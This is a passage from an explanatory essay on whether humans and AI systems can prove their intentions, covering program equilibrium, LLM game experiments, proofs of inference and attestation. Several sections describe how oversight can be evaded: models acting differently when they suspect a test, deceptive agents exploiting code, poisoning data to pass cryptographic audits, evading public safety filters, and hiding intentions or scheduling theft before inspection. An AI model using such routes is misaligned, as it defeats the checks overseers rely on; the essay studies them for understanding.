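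The same method can also hurt applicants. If the college wants only those above 60, it can treat a blank as a 60 and reject it. Everyone at 60 or below then stays silent. The public would have wanted those between 40 and 60, but because the silent applicants average 30, it agrees that the college should reject them. Hiding evidence from critics therefore helps people without proof only when the receiver wants to accept them. A manager who trusts the bookkeeper might welcome a policy of not collecting proofs, because shareholders could not then complain that she had passed over a rival with better proof. But a manager who prefers digital minds could use the same policy to turn good humans away.

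### What a kinder reading costs

A company could promise to rate minds that offer no proof of their intentions more highly than the evidence justifies. The promise would have to be binding, because once an application arrived without proof, the company would do better to return to its skeptical estimate.

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 90% of minds have proof, a skeptical company rates any mind that shows none at 0.24. The company's error is the squared difference between each mind's rating and its true quality, averaged over all minds.

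| Promised rating for silence | Silence penalty | Minds hiding proof, per 1,000 | Increase in the company's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (no promise) | 0.26 | 216 | none |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 270 | 6% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 360 | 48% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 450 | 138% |

The company can remove almost a quarter of the penalty with little increase in error, but removing all of it more than doubles the error. The skeptical rating minimizes the error, so small departures from it add little. Larger departures add more, because each increase in the rating attracts more minds that are hiding something and overrates all those already hiding.

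The loss from such a promise is larger when a bad deal does real damage. In the earlier example with 1,000 minds, a company that accepted every silent mind earned 600 instead of 720. By promising to do so, it would lose 1.5 for each of the 80 trustworthy minds it would otherwise have rejected, more than the 1 it earns from a good deal.

The downside for colleges has been more modest. At the colleges McManus and colleagues studied, enrolled students who had withheld their scores earned first-year grades 0.16 points lower, on a four-point scale, than those who had disclosed them. About 28% of the students who withheld scores averaged below 3.0, compared with 21% of those who disclosed them. In simulations based on their laboratory results, Chen and Jin found that requiring scores produced a better-prepared and more diverse class than 11 of 16 test-optional policies did. Ignoring scores altogether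 always produced the least prepared and least diverse class.

Lenient treatment of applicants without scores may also be temporary. Dessein and colleagues show that if the rule for treating missing scores is fixed and scores are useful, a college will prefer to require them when public pressure is weak enough or when it and the public want nearly the same students. Dartmouth, Yale and Brown announced in early 2024 that they would require scores again, according to an opinion article excerpted by Harvard Kennedy School (2024). Companies would probably face less public pressure than famous universities, so they might drop a promise of leniency sooner.

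### Knowing who could take the test

Liu and Garg ask whether a college can use test scores and still be fair to applicants who had no access to the test. They consider a college fair if applicants who look the same in every other respect face the same range of possible ratings, whether or not they had access. They prove that a college that does not know who had access can be fair in this sense only by ignoring everyone's scores.

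If the college gives silent applicants the same spread of ratings as those who report, an applicant with a poor score will stay silent, since a random draw from that spread is better than the rating she would get by reporting. Once applicants like her stop reporting, those with the next-lowest scores have the same reason to stop, and eventually nobody reports. The college cannot prevent this by making everyone who takes the test report the result, because weak students can decide not to take it. A company faces the same choice as long as it cannot tell minds that are unable to offer proof from minds that are withholding it. It can use digital minds' proofs or treat the bookkeeper as fairly as minds that have them, but not both.

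If the college knows who had access to the test, the usual unraveling leads all applicants with access to report their scores, since the college would take silence as a sign of a low score. For each applicant without access, the college draws a score at random from those that similar applicants get and treats it as real. This admits some applicants who would have been rejected if the college had assumed an average score for them.

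The bookkeeper would benefit from such a lottery. Competing against three digital minds with proven qualities, a human rated at 0.5 wins the job 12.5% of the time. If the company instead drew her rating at random between 0 and 1, she would win 25% of the time, the same as each rival. The average quality of the company's hires would fall slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. But the best humans would win no more often than the rest, because their ratings would be random too.

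Knowing who lacked access helps even without a lottery. In the example with 1,000 minds, if the company could identify the 100 that had no way to let it inspect them, it could accept those and refuse the other silent minds. It would gain 80 good deals and 20 bad ones, raising its earnings from 720 to 780, whereas accepting every silent mind reduced them to 600.

Liu and Garg suggest that colleges could estimate an applicant's access to the test from how many students at their high school took it, or ask applicants for credible statements that they could not take it. A personhood credential would serve a similar purpose for the bookkeeper, probably more reliably.

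### Where the comparison breaks down

A student who misses the test can usually take it next year, so a college that distrusts applications without scores gives her a reason to do so. The bookkeeper cannot answer the same distrust by proving her intentions, and she would face it whenever she applied for a job. A college can also defend a strict policy by paying for more test sites and waiving fees, but a company cannot buy its human applicants a way to prove their intentions.

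Test scores are also much weaker evidence than a proof of intention would be. At Dartmouth, SAT scores explained 22% of the variation in first-year grades, so even a perfect score left much doubt, and an applicant without a score could still compete on her school record. A mind that could prove it would keep a deal would leave little doubt, so a rival with only references would find it hard to compete. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a college that admits the wrong student usually gets someone with lower grades, while a company that trusts the wrong mind with its payments could lose the money.

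## Programs that read each other's code, and the player who cannot be read

A company that has no proof of the bookkeeper's intentions can still estimate how honest she is, and her silence hurts her by lowering that estimate. Instead of estimating, some digital minds that can read each other's code may cooperate only with minds they can prove will cooperate in return. The bookkeeper has no code to read, so this rule excludes her even if everyone thinks well of her.

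### A dilemma that readable programs can solve

Suppose two traders who will never meet again agree to swap goods by post. Each can send what it promised (cooperate) or an empty box (defect). A trader's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trader cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Trader defects | 5 | 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. A trader gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two selfish traders therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Promises don't help, because a trader who makes one still gains by breaking it.

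In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One of his programs cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, so each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

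The exact-copy rule is fragile, since two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their text differs by one space. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a more flexible program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length, cooperates if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can get DUPOC to cooperate and then defect against it.

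It is less obvious what two DUPOCs do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. Critch and colleagues put the question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% guessed that the search would fail and both would defect. In fact both cooperate if they search long enough proofs. This follows from a version of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

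1. Write a sentence that reads, "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate."
2. If that sentence had a proof, the programs could use it to prove that both of them cooperate.
3. Each program cooperates when it finds such a proof. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is exactly what the sentence claims.
4. These steps therefore prove the sentence, and because it now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

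The two programs can have different code and be written in different programming languages. Roughly speaking, DUPOC also cooperates with any program that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic version, which cooperates with 90% probability if it can prove that the other program is at least 90% likely to cooperate. When two such programs meet, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

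### The player with no code

If the bookkeeper trades with DUPOC, it has no code of hers to reason about, so its search finds nothing and it defects. She gets 0 if she sends her goods and 1 if she sends an empty box, while two readable traders get 3 each. Her intentions make no difference to how DUPOC treats her. The rule gives even an honest person a reason to defect, since she does better by sending an empty box. Someone who later looked at the records might conclude that humans are bad partners.

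DUPOC does not assess the bookkeeper's character, so there need not be a silence penalty here. A good opinion of her would not help her anyway, because a selfish trader that was certain she would cooperate would get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Readable programs can cooperate because each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The bookkeeper could also read DUPOC's code and resolve to cooperate only if DUPOC does, but she cannot show that she has resolved to do so.

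Selfish traders would have got 1 each without readable code, so the bookkeeper is no worse off in this one game. But she is worse off if traders can choose their partners, because a trader that can get 3 from a readable partner has no reason to settle for 1 with her. Humans might end up trading mostly with each other.

The same rule excludes some cooperative programs. Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC does not reward opponents made of "spaghetti code", which is too tangled for it to analyze efficiently, even if they would have cooperated. A search limited to proofs of ten characters cannot even establish that a program which always defects will defect, while a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty. If a cooperative AI has an unfamiliar architecture, the proof that it will cooperate might be too long for others to find.

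Trying every possible proof in alphabetical order also takes far too long in practice. Critch and colleagues note that two DUPOCs could finish in a fraction of a second if they first tried a proof already known to work. Minds built to a common standard could therefore cooperate quickly, while an equally honest mind built differently would have to rely on a long search that might fail.

Critch and colleagues also study a more trusting rule, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which would cooperate with the bookkeeper because it could never prove that she would defect. But it would cooperate with every unreadable crook for the same reason, and get 0 each time. Two CUPODs also defect against each other, by the same theorem that makes two DUPOCs cooperate, because a proof that both defect would lead both to defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency,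 and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. With the payoffs here, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0, so minds that adopt the trusting rule may not keep it for long.

### Language models as readers of code

Ordinary programs have been poor at reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models read code much better.

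Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84%. A reader like this would exclude fewer cooperative programs because of how they look. However, the test programs were all written in ordinary Python, which is very different from an unfamiliar kind of mind.

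Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. From the second stage on, each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing its own. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximize their payoff. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's code, but they did not score much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated evolution among the three types, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

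The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterward, when they relied on the history of play. This suggests that reading code matters most when players have no shared history. It does not show that a track record can replace readable code, because the agents writing the programs could still see the opponent's last program.

Language models may also follow a looser version of the exact-copy rule. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With no information about the other player, the eight newer models defected essentially every time. The researchers then told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. (Of the other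 newer models, GPT 5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but not at all at 100%.)

Many of the models treated similarity as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose that chance is s, and that the other player defects if it does not make the same choice. With the payoffs here, cooperating yields 3s on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better if s is above one third. This reasoning requires no proof, but a human might well score low on similarity to a language model. Kundu and colleagues also found that models tended to judge each other highly similar after reading each other's reasoning. They did not test whether a model would judge a human the same way.

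### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaced code with short documents in plain English. In his game, one player (the "dictator") either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's document implies. Each of the nine strategies, which total about 500 words, played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself.

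| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | those who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators who refuse to share with selfish players | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | those who would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | those who share with other reciprocators | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | those who seem cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
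| Universalizability | those whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | those whose choices depend on whom they face | 52.9 |
| Generous | everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | no one | 40.4 |

Strategies that shared conditionally did better than the two that ignored the other player. Glass assumes that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so half the money is worth 3.43 to a player and all of it is worth 4.11. By sharing, the dictator loses 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43, so one share received offsets about five shares given. It is therefore worth sharing with quite a few players to get one more to share in return.

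A player also loses a lot when others misjudge her. Seven of the eight other strategies shared with Mirror, but only one shared with Selfish. If a human behaved exactly like Mirror but had no document, and the others treated her as they treated Selfish, she would lose six shares. She would have to withhold about 30 shares to make up for that, but she has only eight opponents.

Glass calls a strategy legible if others classify it correctly based on how it behaves. To programs that rely on proof, a strategy is legible only if they can prove how it behaves, so rewriting it can make it unrecognizable. A language model can recognize a strategy that has been reworded, but it sometimes makes mistakes. When two other models repeated the first model's 81 decisions in Glass, they agreed with it on 79 and 78. The disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a strategy was too generous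 to selfish players.

The outcome also depends on the judge's habits. When two Mirrors meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. The model chose sharing because it treated Mirror as a friendly strategy. A less charitable judge could have followed the same documents and chosen taking, leaving both with nothing as recipients.

### Could a human publish a strategy?

Glass notes that plain-language strategies make the game accessible to humans. The bookkeeper could write "I will treat you as you would treat me" as easily as any AI, and a judge could understand her strategy without reading her mind. One document, Conditional cooperator, even helps players who are hard to classify, because it says to treat plausible ambiguity as a sign of cooperation.

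But in the game, the judge carries out whatever the document implies, so nobody can publish one strategy and follow another. In real life, the bookkeeper would still make each decision herself, and a crook could publish the same document. Glass raises a similar problem for AI systems. Outside the game, others have to investigate how a system behaves, and the system may behave well because it is being investigated.

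She could make the document binding by handing the decision to a program. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that people may reach better outcomes by delegating decisions to AI representatives, which can make commitments that others can verify. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that people can delegate conditional commitments to smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. If the traders were exchanging digital files, a program could hold the bookkeeper's file and release it only if the other trader's program was going to send its file. The other trader would still need evidence of which program was in charge (see "What AI systems can prove about themselves in 2026"). Delegation would work less well for a year of bookkeeping, which needs her judgment.

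Another way is to make it expensive to break the promise. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments and legal contracts among the devices that can enforce commitments. In one of the arrangements in *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of cooperation among language models, players can agree to pay each other depending on what each of them does. Suppose the two traders agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Both traders should cooperate, and neither has to be readable. Someone does have to be able to tell afterward who defected, and the bookkeeper must have something to lose. (The section "Humans who want AI systems to believe their promises"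 discusses deposits and guarantors.)

She might also work through an institution that is easier to read than she is. A firm that requires two signatures for every payment, for example, gives outsiders something to check that no single employee could offer. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the prediction can be self-fulfilling, with no outside enforcement. They conjecture that a formal proof along these lines exists.

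### When others can see only part of a mind

Most minds will be partly readable. Duclaux and colleagues study this case by giving each program only probabilities for which of eight programs it faces. A program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would normally cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which they call its caution. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

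Cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 is enough. If programs require certainty, full transparency is necessary. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs and on payoffs that differ slightly from those used here, but the pattern suggests that a partly readable mind could take part in dealings if others are not too cautious.

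The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what it will do without changing anything the other player observes. They prove that if both players can do this, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, leaving aside random choices of program. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, and it is enough for one player to have undetectable deviations. That player will defect, since defecting always leaves it better off and goes unnoticed, and the other will defect in response.

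A company could therefore learn a great deal about the bookkeeper from references and interviews and still be unable to cooperate with her in a one-off deal. The information doesn't restrain her if she could decide to steal tomorrow without changing anything the company has seen. The theorem assumes she cares only about the listed payoffs. This is unfair to a bookkeeper who would hate to steal, but the company can't see how she feels about stealing either. The same goes for an AI that others know only through testing. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter bad behavior only if the AI can't distinguish them from real situations.

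### Dealing with the same partner again

A player who cannot prove what it will do can still be punished later for what it did. Suppose that after each exchange there is a chance r that the same two traders will deal again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A trader that always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − r). One that defects immediately gets 5 now and 1 in every later exchange, for an expected total of 5 + r/(1 − r). Cooperating is at least as good if:

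r ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

So if the traders expect at least two exchanges on average, the bookkeeper can get 3 each time, just as readable traders do. The others only need to see what she sent, not her code.

This assumes that the other trader always notices a defection. If each defection is detected with probability c, the chance of another exchange must be at least 1/(1 + c). A trader who opens an empty box notices at once, so c is 1 and the requirement is still 0.5. If a theft from the company's accounts has only a 10% chance of being detected, the requirement rises to about 0.91. Better auditing would therefore partly substitute for a proof of intention.

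The prospect of future dealings can also justify cooperating with a mind that is probably untrustworthy. In the earlier example where 90% of trustworthy minds could prove themselves, a silent mind was only 29% likely to be trustworthy. Suppose trustworthy minds cooperate until the other side defects, and untrustworthy ones always defect. A trader should still start by cooperating with a silent mind if the chance of another exchange is at least 0.69, because it loses only one exchange if the mind turns out to be untrustworthy. If 99% of trustworthy minds could prove themselves, a silent mind would be only 4% likely to be trustworthy, and the chance of another exchange would have to be at least 0.93.

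The bookkeeper still has to get that first exchange. If each exchange has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, the trader can expect a total of 30 from a readable partner but only 15 from a silent mind that is 29% likely to be trustworthy. A trader that can deal with only one of them will choose the readable partner, and the bookkeeper will never build the record that would have shown she was reliable.

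A known end date is another problem. In theory, both sides defect in the last exchange because nobody can punish them afterward, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models and found that not all of them behave this way. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, while Google's newest models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected when punishment was impossible. With partners that behave like Google's models, the bookkeeper would be better off with a contract that might be renewed than with one that certainly ends after a year.

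How much repetition helps depends on how much a player can gain from a single defection. That gain was 5 in the examples above. If it is larger, the traders need a better chance of meeting again:

| Chance of another exchange | Average number of exchanges | Largest payoff from defecting at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 201 |

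In a one-off exchange, cooperation fails if defecting yields even slightly more than the 3 from cooperating. An unreadable player therefore loses most in one-off dealings, such as selling a house to a stranger, where readable minds could still trust each other. A long-serving bookkeeper is much better placed, unless the company gives her access to so much money that stealing it once would be worth more than keeping her job.

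## What AI systems can prove about themselves in 2026

As of December 2026, no AI system can prove its intentions, unlike some of the minds in the economic models. AI providers can prove narrower things, such as which model wrote an answer, whether a particular safety filter checked it, and whether a hidden number is below a limit. A company that hired an AI to run its payments could get all of these proofs and still not know whether the AI would steal.

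### Which model wrote the answer

People who use an AI model over the internet see only the text it returns, so they might not notice if the provider secretly ran a smaller model to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving which model answered. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the model, a short string that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without revealing them. It can then supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced a given answer.

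A short proof can cover billions of calculations because the checker tests them all at once. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a similar system for models whose weights are public. The prover writes the model's run as a long list of equations, one for each small step. Let e be the difference between the two sides of an equation, which is zero if the model carried out that step correctly. In essence, the checker multiplies each difference by a random number r and adds up the results:

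r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₙeₙ = 0

If every step is correct, the sum is zero whatever the random numbers are. If any step is wrong, the sum will almost certainly not be zero, because the prover had to commit to every step before it knew the random numbers. Further rounds of random questions save the checker from doing the addition itself. Solberg puts the chance that a false statement passes any one round at about 1 in 10³¹.

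Making the proof is slow. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a run of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) through a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, though the proof costs only about 6 cents. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

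Each Sable proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. In one test, Sable's version had the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. The provider therefore has to serve customers the whole-number version, because the proof applies only to that version.

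*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this problem by checking random samples of the original computation and allowing for rounding. The guarantee is looser, and at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation behind every answer and still pass.

*Attestation* takes much less computation. It is a signed report from trusted hardware that identifies the running software. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads, then signs the fingerprint with a key that the program's owner cannot extract. A customer can compare this fingerprint with one computed from the published code. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for a full attestation of a processor and GPU. But the customer has to trust the chip vendor to protect its keys and to have made tamper-proof hardware.

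A third method is to run the model again and compare the answers. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) treats all three methods as ways to check that an AI agent carried out the computation it declared. Repeated runs often differ slightly, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the differences come from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce exactly.

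| Method | Added cost | What the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 71 to 93 times the time needed to process the prompt | cryptography |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times the running time | cryptography |
| Attestation | 3% to 15% fewer answers from the same hardware | the chip vendor |
| Running the model again | one more run | a checker with the weights and the full prompt |

### Safety filters and spending limits

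Attestation can also show that a safety filter ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put a public filter and a developer's private agent inside isolated hardware rented from Amazon. The hardware signs a report that covers the filter's code, the user's message and the answer. The user can check the report in 5 milliseconds, without the developer having to reveal how the agent works. The isolated hardware made answers take 25% to 38% longer, and producing each report added about a tenth of a second. The check failed every time the researchers tampered with the filter, the report or the answer.

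A user who can verify that a safety filter ran still doesn't know that the answer is safe. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in the researchers' tests. Users can verify the filter only because its code is public, and a malicious developer can study the same code to find ways around it. The researchers warn developers not to advertise proof that the filter ran as proof of safety.

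Proofs about a single number are far faster, because they don't have to cover a model's whole run. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that has to show a client's order is within a $10 million limit without revealing that the order is for $7.35 million. The agent commits to the amount, then proves that neither the amount nor the limit minus the amount is negative. For an order of $12.5 million, the difference would be negative, so no valid proof would exist. A proof of this type takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check.

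But the proof covers only the number the agent committed to. An agent with an order for $12.5 million could commit to $7.35 million instead and correctly prove that $7.35 million is within the limit. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a bigger obstacle than the computation needed to produce the proof.

The proposed remedy is an attestation that a particular program read the number from the company's records. The proof and the attestation each contain a fingerprint tied to the other, so nobody can replace either one. Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a stand-in for the trusted hardware. Even with real hardware, the program would need a secure connection to the records, because an attestation shows which program ran but not whether someone fed it false data.

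A company could use such proofs to enforce a spending limit on an AI that runs its payments, but not to check whether the AI handled a suspicious invoice with good judgment. Gopalakrishna notes that questions such as whether a message is appropriate for a client do not translate well into arithmetic.

### Audits that a dishonest provider can pass

Some researchers have tried to prove that a model as a whole has a desirable property, such as accuracy or fairness. The provider commits to a model, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that this model did well on an auditor's test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a provider can pass such an audit with a bad model without breaking any of the cryptography.

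A provider can cheat an audit if it sees the test data before committing to a model. It can then design training data that makes the model do well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one case, a model scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable.

A proof of how the provider trained the model might not help. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs about training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the attack, however, only the data is corrupt, so the provider could still prove that it had followed the standard training procedure.

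Luck and colleagues address this by testing the committed model on data independent of both the model and its training data. They prove that a model that passes will have the property in use, within a small margin of error, if the real cases come from the same source as the test cases. That condition is reasonable for a model that reads medical scans, but much harder to meet for a mind that might behave differently when it believes someone is testing it.

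### Why a proof of computation is not a proof of intention

Suppose the AI applicant gets the payments job. For each invoice x, the company could get a proof that the AI's weights W produced the payment order y. In symbols, the proof establishes that

y = F(W, x)

where F is the rule for running the model. This equation holds for an AI that intends to keep the deal, and it holds equally for one that is waiting for a larger sum to steal. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, makes a similar point about truth: a model can compute a false answer without any error in the computation, and the proof will be valid. Song's system likewise protects customers from a provider that swaps the model, but explicitly does not cover a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short.

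To prove an intention, the company would need a different statement, P(W), where P is a calculation on the weights W that gives "yes" only if the AI intends to keep the deal. Cryptographers could in principle prove the result of P without revealing W, but nobody knows how to write P down. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, would have to identify which property of the network is the intention, and they have not yet done so. A model's aims may also change with how a situation is described, in which case its weights alone would not determine what it intends.

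The company might try to avoid the problem by defining a good intention as good conduct, so that P(W) means "this AI will not steal, whatever input it receives". But the company could not check every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ inputs of just ten tokens. A shorter proof would have to use some regularity in the network, so someone would again have to understand how the network works.

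Testing a random sample of inputs is more practical. Zhou gives a formula for repeated checks that applies here. If an AI behaves well in all of n randomly chosen cases, the company can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of such cases. That limit is about 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000.

This works only if the AI treats the tests like real cases. Language models sometimes voice a suspicion that someone is testing them. Good behavior is weaker evidence of good intentions when the model suspects a test, even though it might have behaved just as well without the suspicion. Fresh test data stops the provider from preparing for a particular test, but the model can still recognize that it is being tested.

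Real work is better evidence, and proof of identity gives an AI an advantage over the bookkeeper in collecting it. Suppose the AI can prove that it is the same model that has run payments at 1,000 other companies for a year each, with no thefts. If those years are a fair sample, then by Zhou's formula its yearly rate of theft is below 0.3%. A bookkeeper who has worked for 30 years without a theft can show only that her rate is below about 10%.

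The AI's record would itself need to be backed by evidence. In Basu's system, the software that runs the AI uses a key the AI cannot read to sign a receipt for every action the AI takes through an outside tool. Checking the receipts adds less than 15 milliseconds per answer, and it exposed 94% of the AI's references to actions that never happened. Even a perfect record would not prove that the AI would never steal. The 1,000 companies employed copies of one mind, so if that mind would steal only from accounts holding more than $10 million, a thousand years with smaller accounts would not reveal this.

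### When some proofs are false

Suppose a laboratory eventually produces a good but imperfect test P. In the earlier example with 1,000 minds, 720 trustworthy minds showed proof, while 80 trustworthy and 200 untrustworthy minds showed none. A mind that showed no proof was therefore 29% likely to be trustworthy.

If half of the untrustworthy minds can also pass the test, the company sees 820 proofs, 720 of them from trustworthy minds. Its trust in a mind with proof falls from 100% to 88%. The silent group has lost 100 untrustworthy minds, so trust in a silent mind rises to 80 ÷ 180, or 44%. The silence penalty shrinks from 51 to 36 percentage points.

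| Untrustworthy minds with a false proof | Trust in a mind with proof | Trust in a silent mind | Company's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 29% | 720 |
| 25% | 94% | 35% | 670 |
| 50% | 88% | 44% | 620 |
| 60% | 86% | 50% | 600 |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 600 |

We assume, as before, that a good deal earns the company 1 and a bad deal loses it 1. Once 60% of untrustworthy minds can get a false proof, the company earns no more than it did before anyone could prove anything. Above 60%, it earns more if it also hires silent minds.

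In the last row, trustworthy and untrustworthy minds are equally likely to have a proof, so a proof is no evidence of trustworthiness. Today's proofs of which model is running belong in this row when the company has no record to connect them to, because a treacherous AI can prove which model it is as easily as an honest one can.

False proofs help the bookkeeper most if the company knows she is human and could not have had a proof. It then rates her at 80%. She is 20 points behind a mind with a proof if proofs are perfect, but only 8 points behind if half of untrustworthy minds can cheat, and good references might make up that difference.

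Proofs that can be faked do the most damage in jobs where a bad deal is very costly. If proofs were perfect, the company could safely hire a mind with proof however much a bad deal would cost. If half of untrustworthy minds cheat, the company should refuse even minds with proof when a bad deal loses more than 7.2 times what a good one earns. It would then hire nobody, since it trusts the bookkeeper, which has no proof, even less.

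The company also has to know that some proofs are false. If it assumed they were all genuine, it would expect to earn 720 but actually earn 620. It would also keep estimating that 29% of silent minds were trustworthy, when the true figure was 44%.

### Whether minds could ever prove their intentions

Optimists expect advanced AIs to understand neural networks much better than people do. An AI that could get better deals by being easy to read would also have a reason to rebuild itself in a simpler form. If so, the first very capable AIs might be as hard to read as humans, and their successors much easier. An AI might also be able to make a deal without exposing its whole mind. It could hand the deal to a small network trained for that purpose, let the other side inspect how that network was trained, and use attestation to show that it was in control.

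Skeptics point out that today's AIs come out of training and not out of a blueprint, so they may stay as messy inside as brains are. Two AIs with different training might have less in common than two humans, who share an evolutionary history. Complete access may not bring understanding either. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still cannot fully predict what it will do. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the map leaves out how strongly the neurons affect one another, whereas an AI's weights include this information.)

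An inspection can also come too late, because an AI could have scheduled a transfer or left a program running on another machine before it opened itself to inspection. The company would then find no dishonest intentions but still lose its money. A mind much more capable than its inspectors might hide its intentions even during the inspection.

If minds of similar ability cannot read each other, they could pay a much more capable system to inspect them both, but only if their deals were worth more than the system cost to run. They could also rely on intermediaries. An AI that cannot read a stranger might trust a second AI that has a similar design and knows the stranger from past dealings. However, trust weakens along such a chain. If three links are each 90% reliable and fail independently, the chain is about 73% reliable.

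The disagreement depends largely on whether it is easier to hide an intention or to find one, and nobody has measured this for advanced AIs. Proofs seem likely to come first for AIs that do narrow jobs. A network that only approves or rejects invoices has fewer ways to cheat than a general-purpose mind, and its inspectors have a clearer idea of what to look for.

### Which minds would fall behind first

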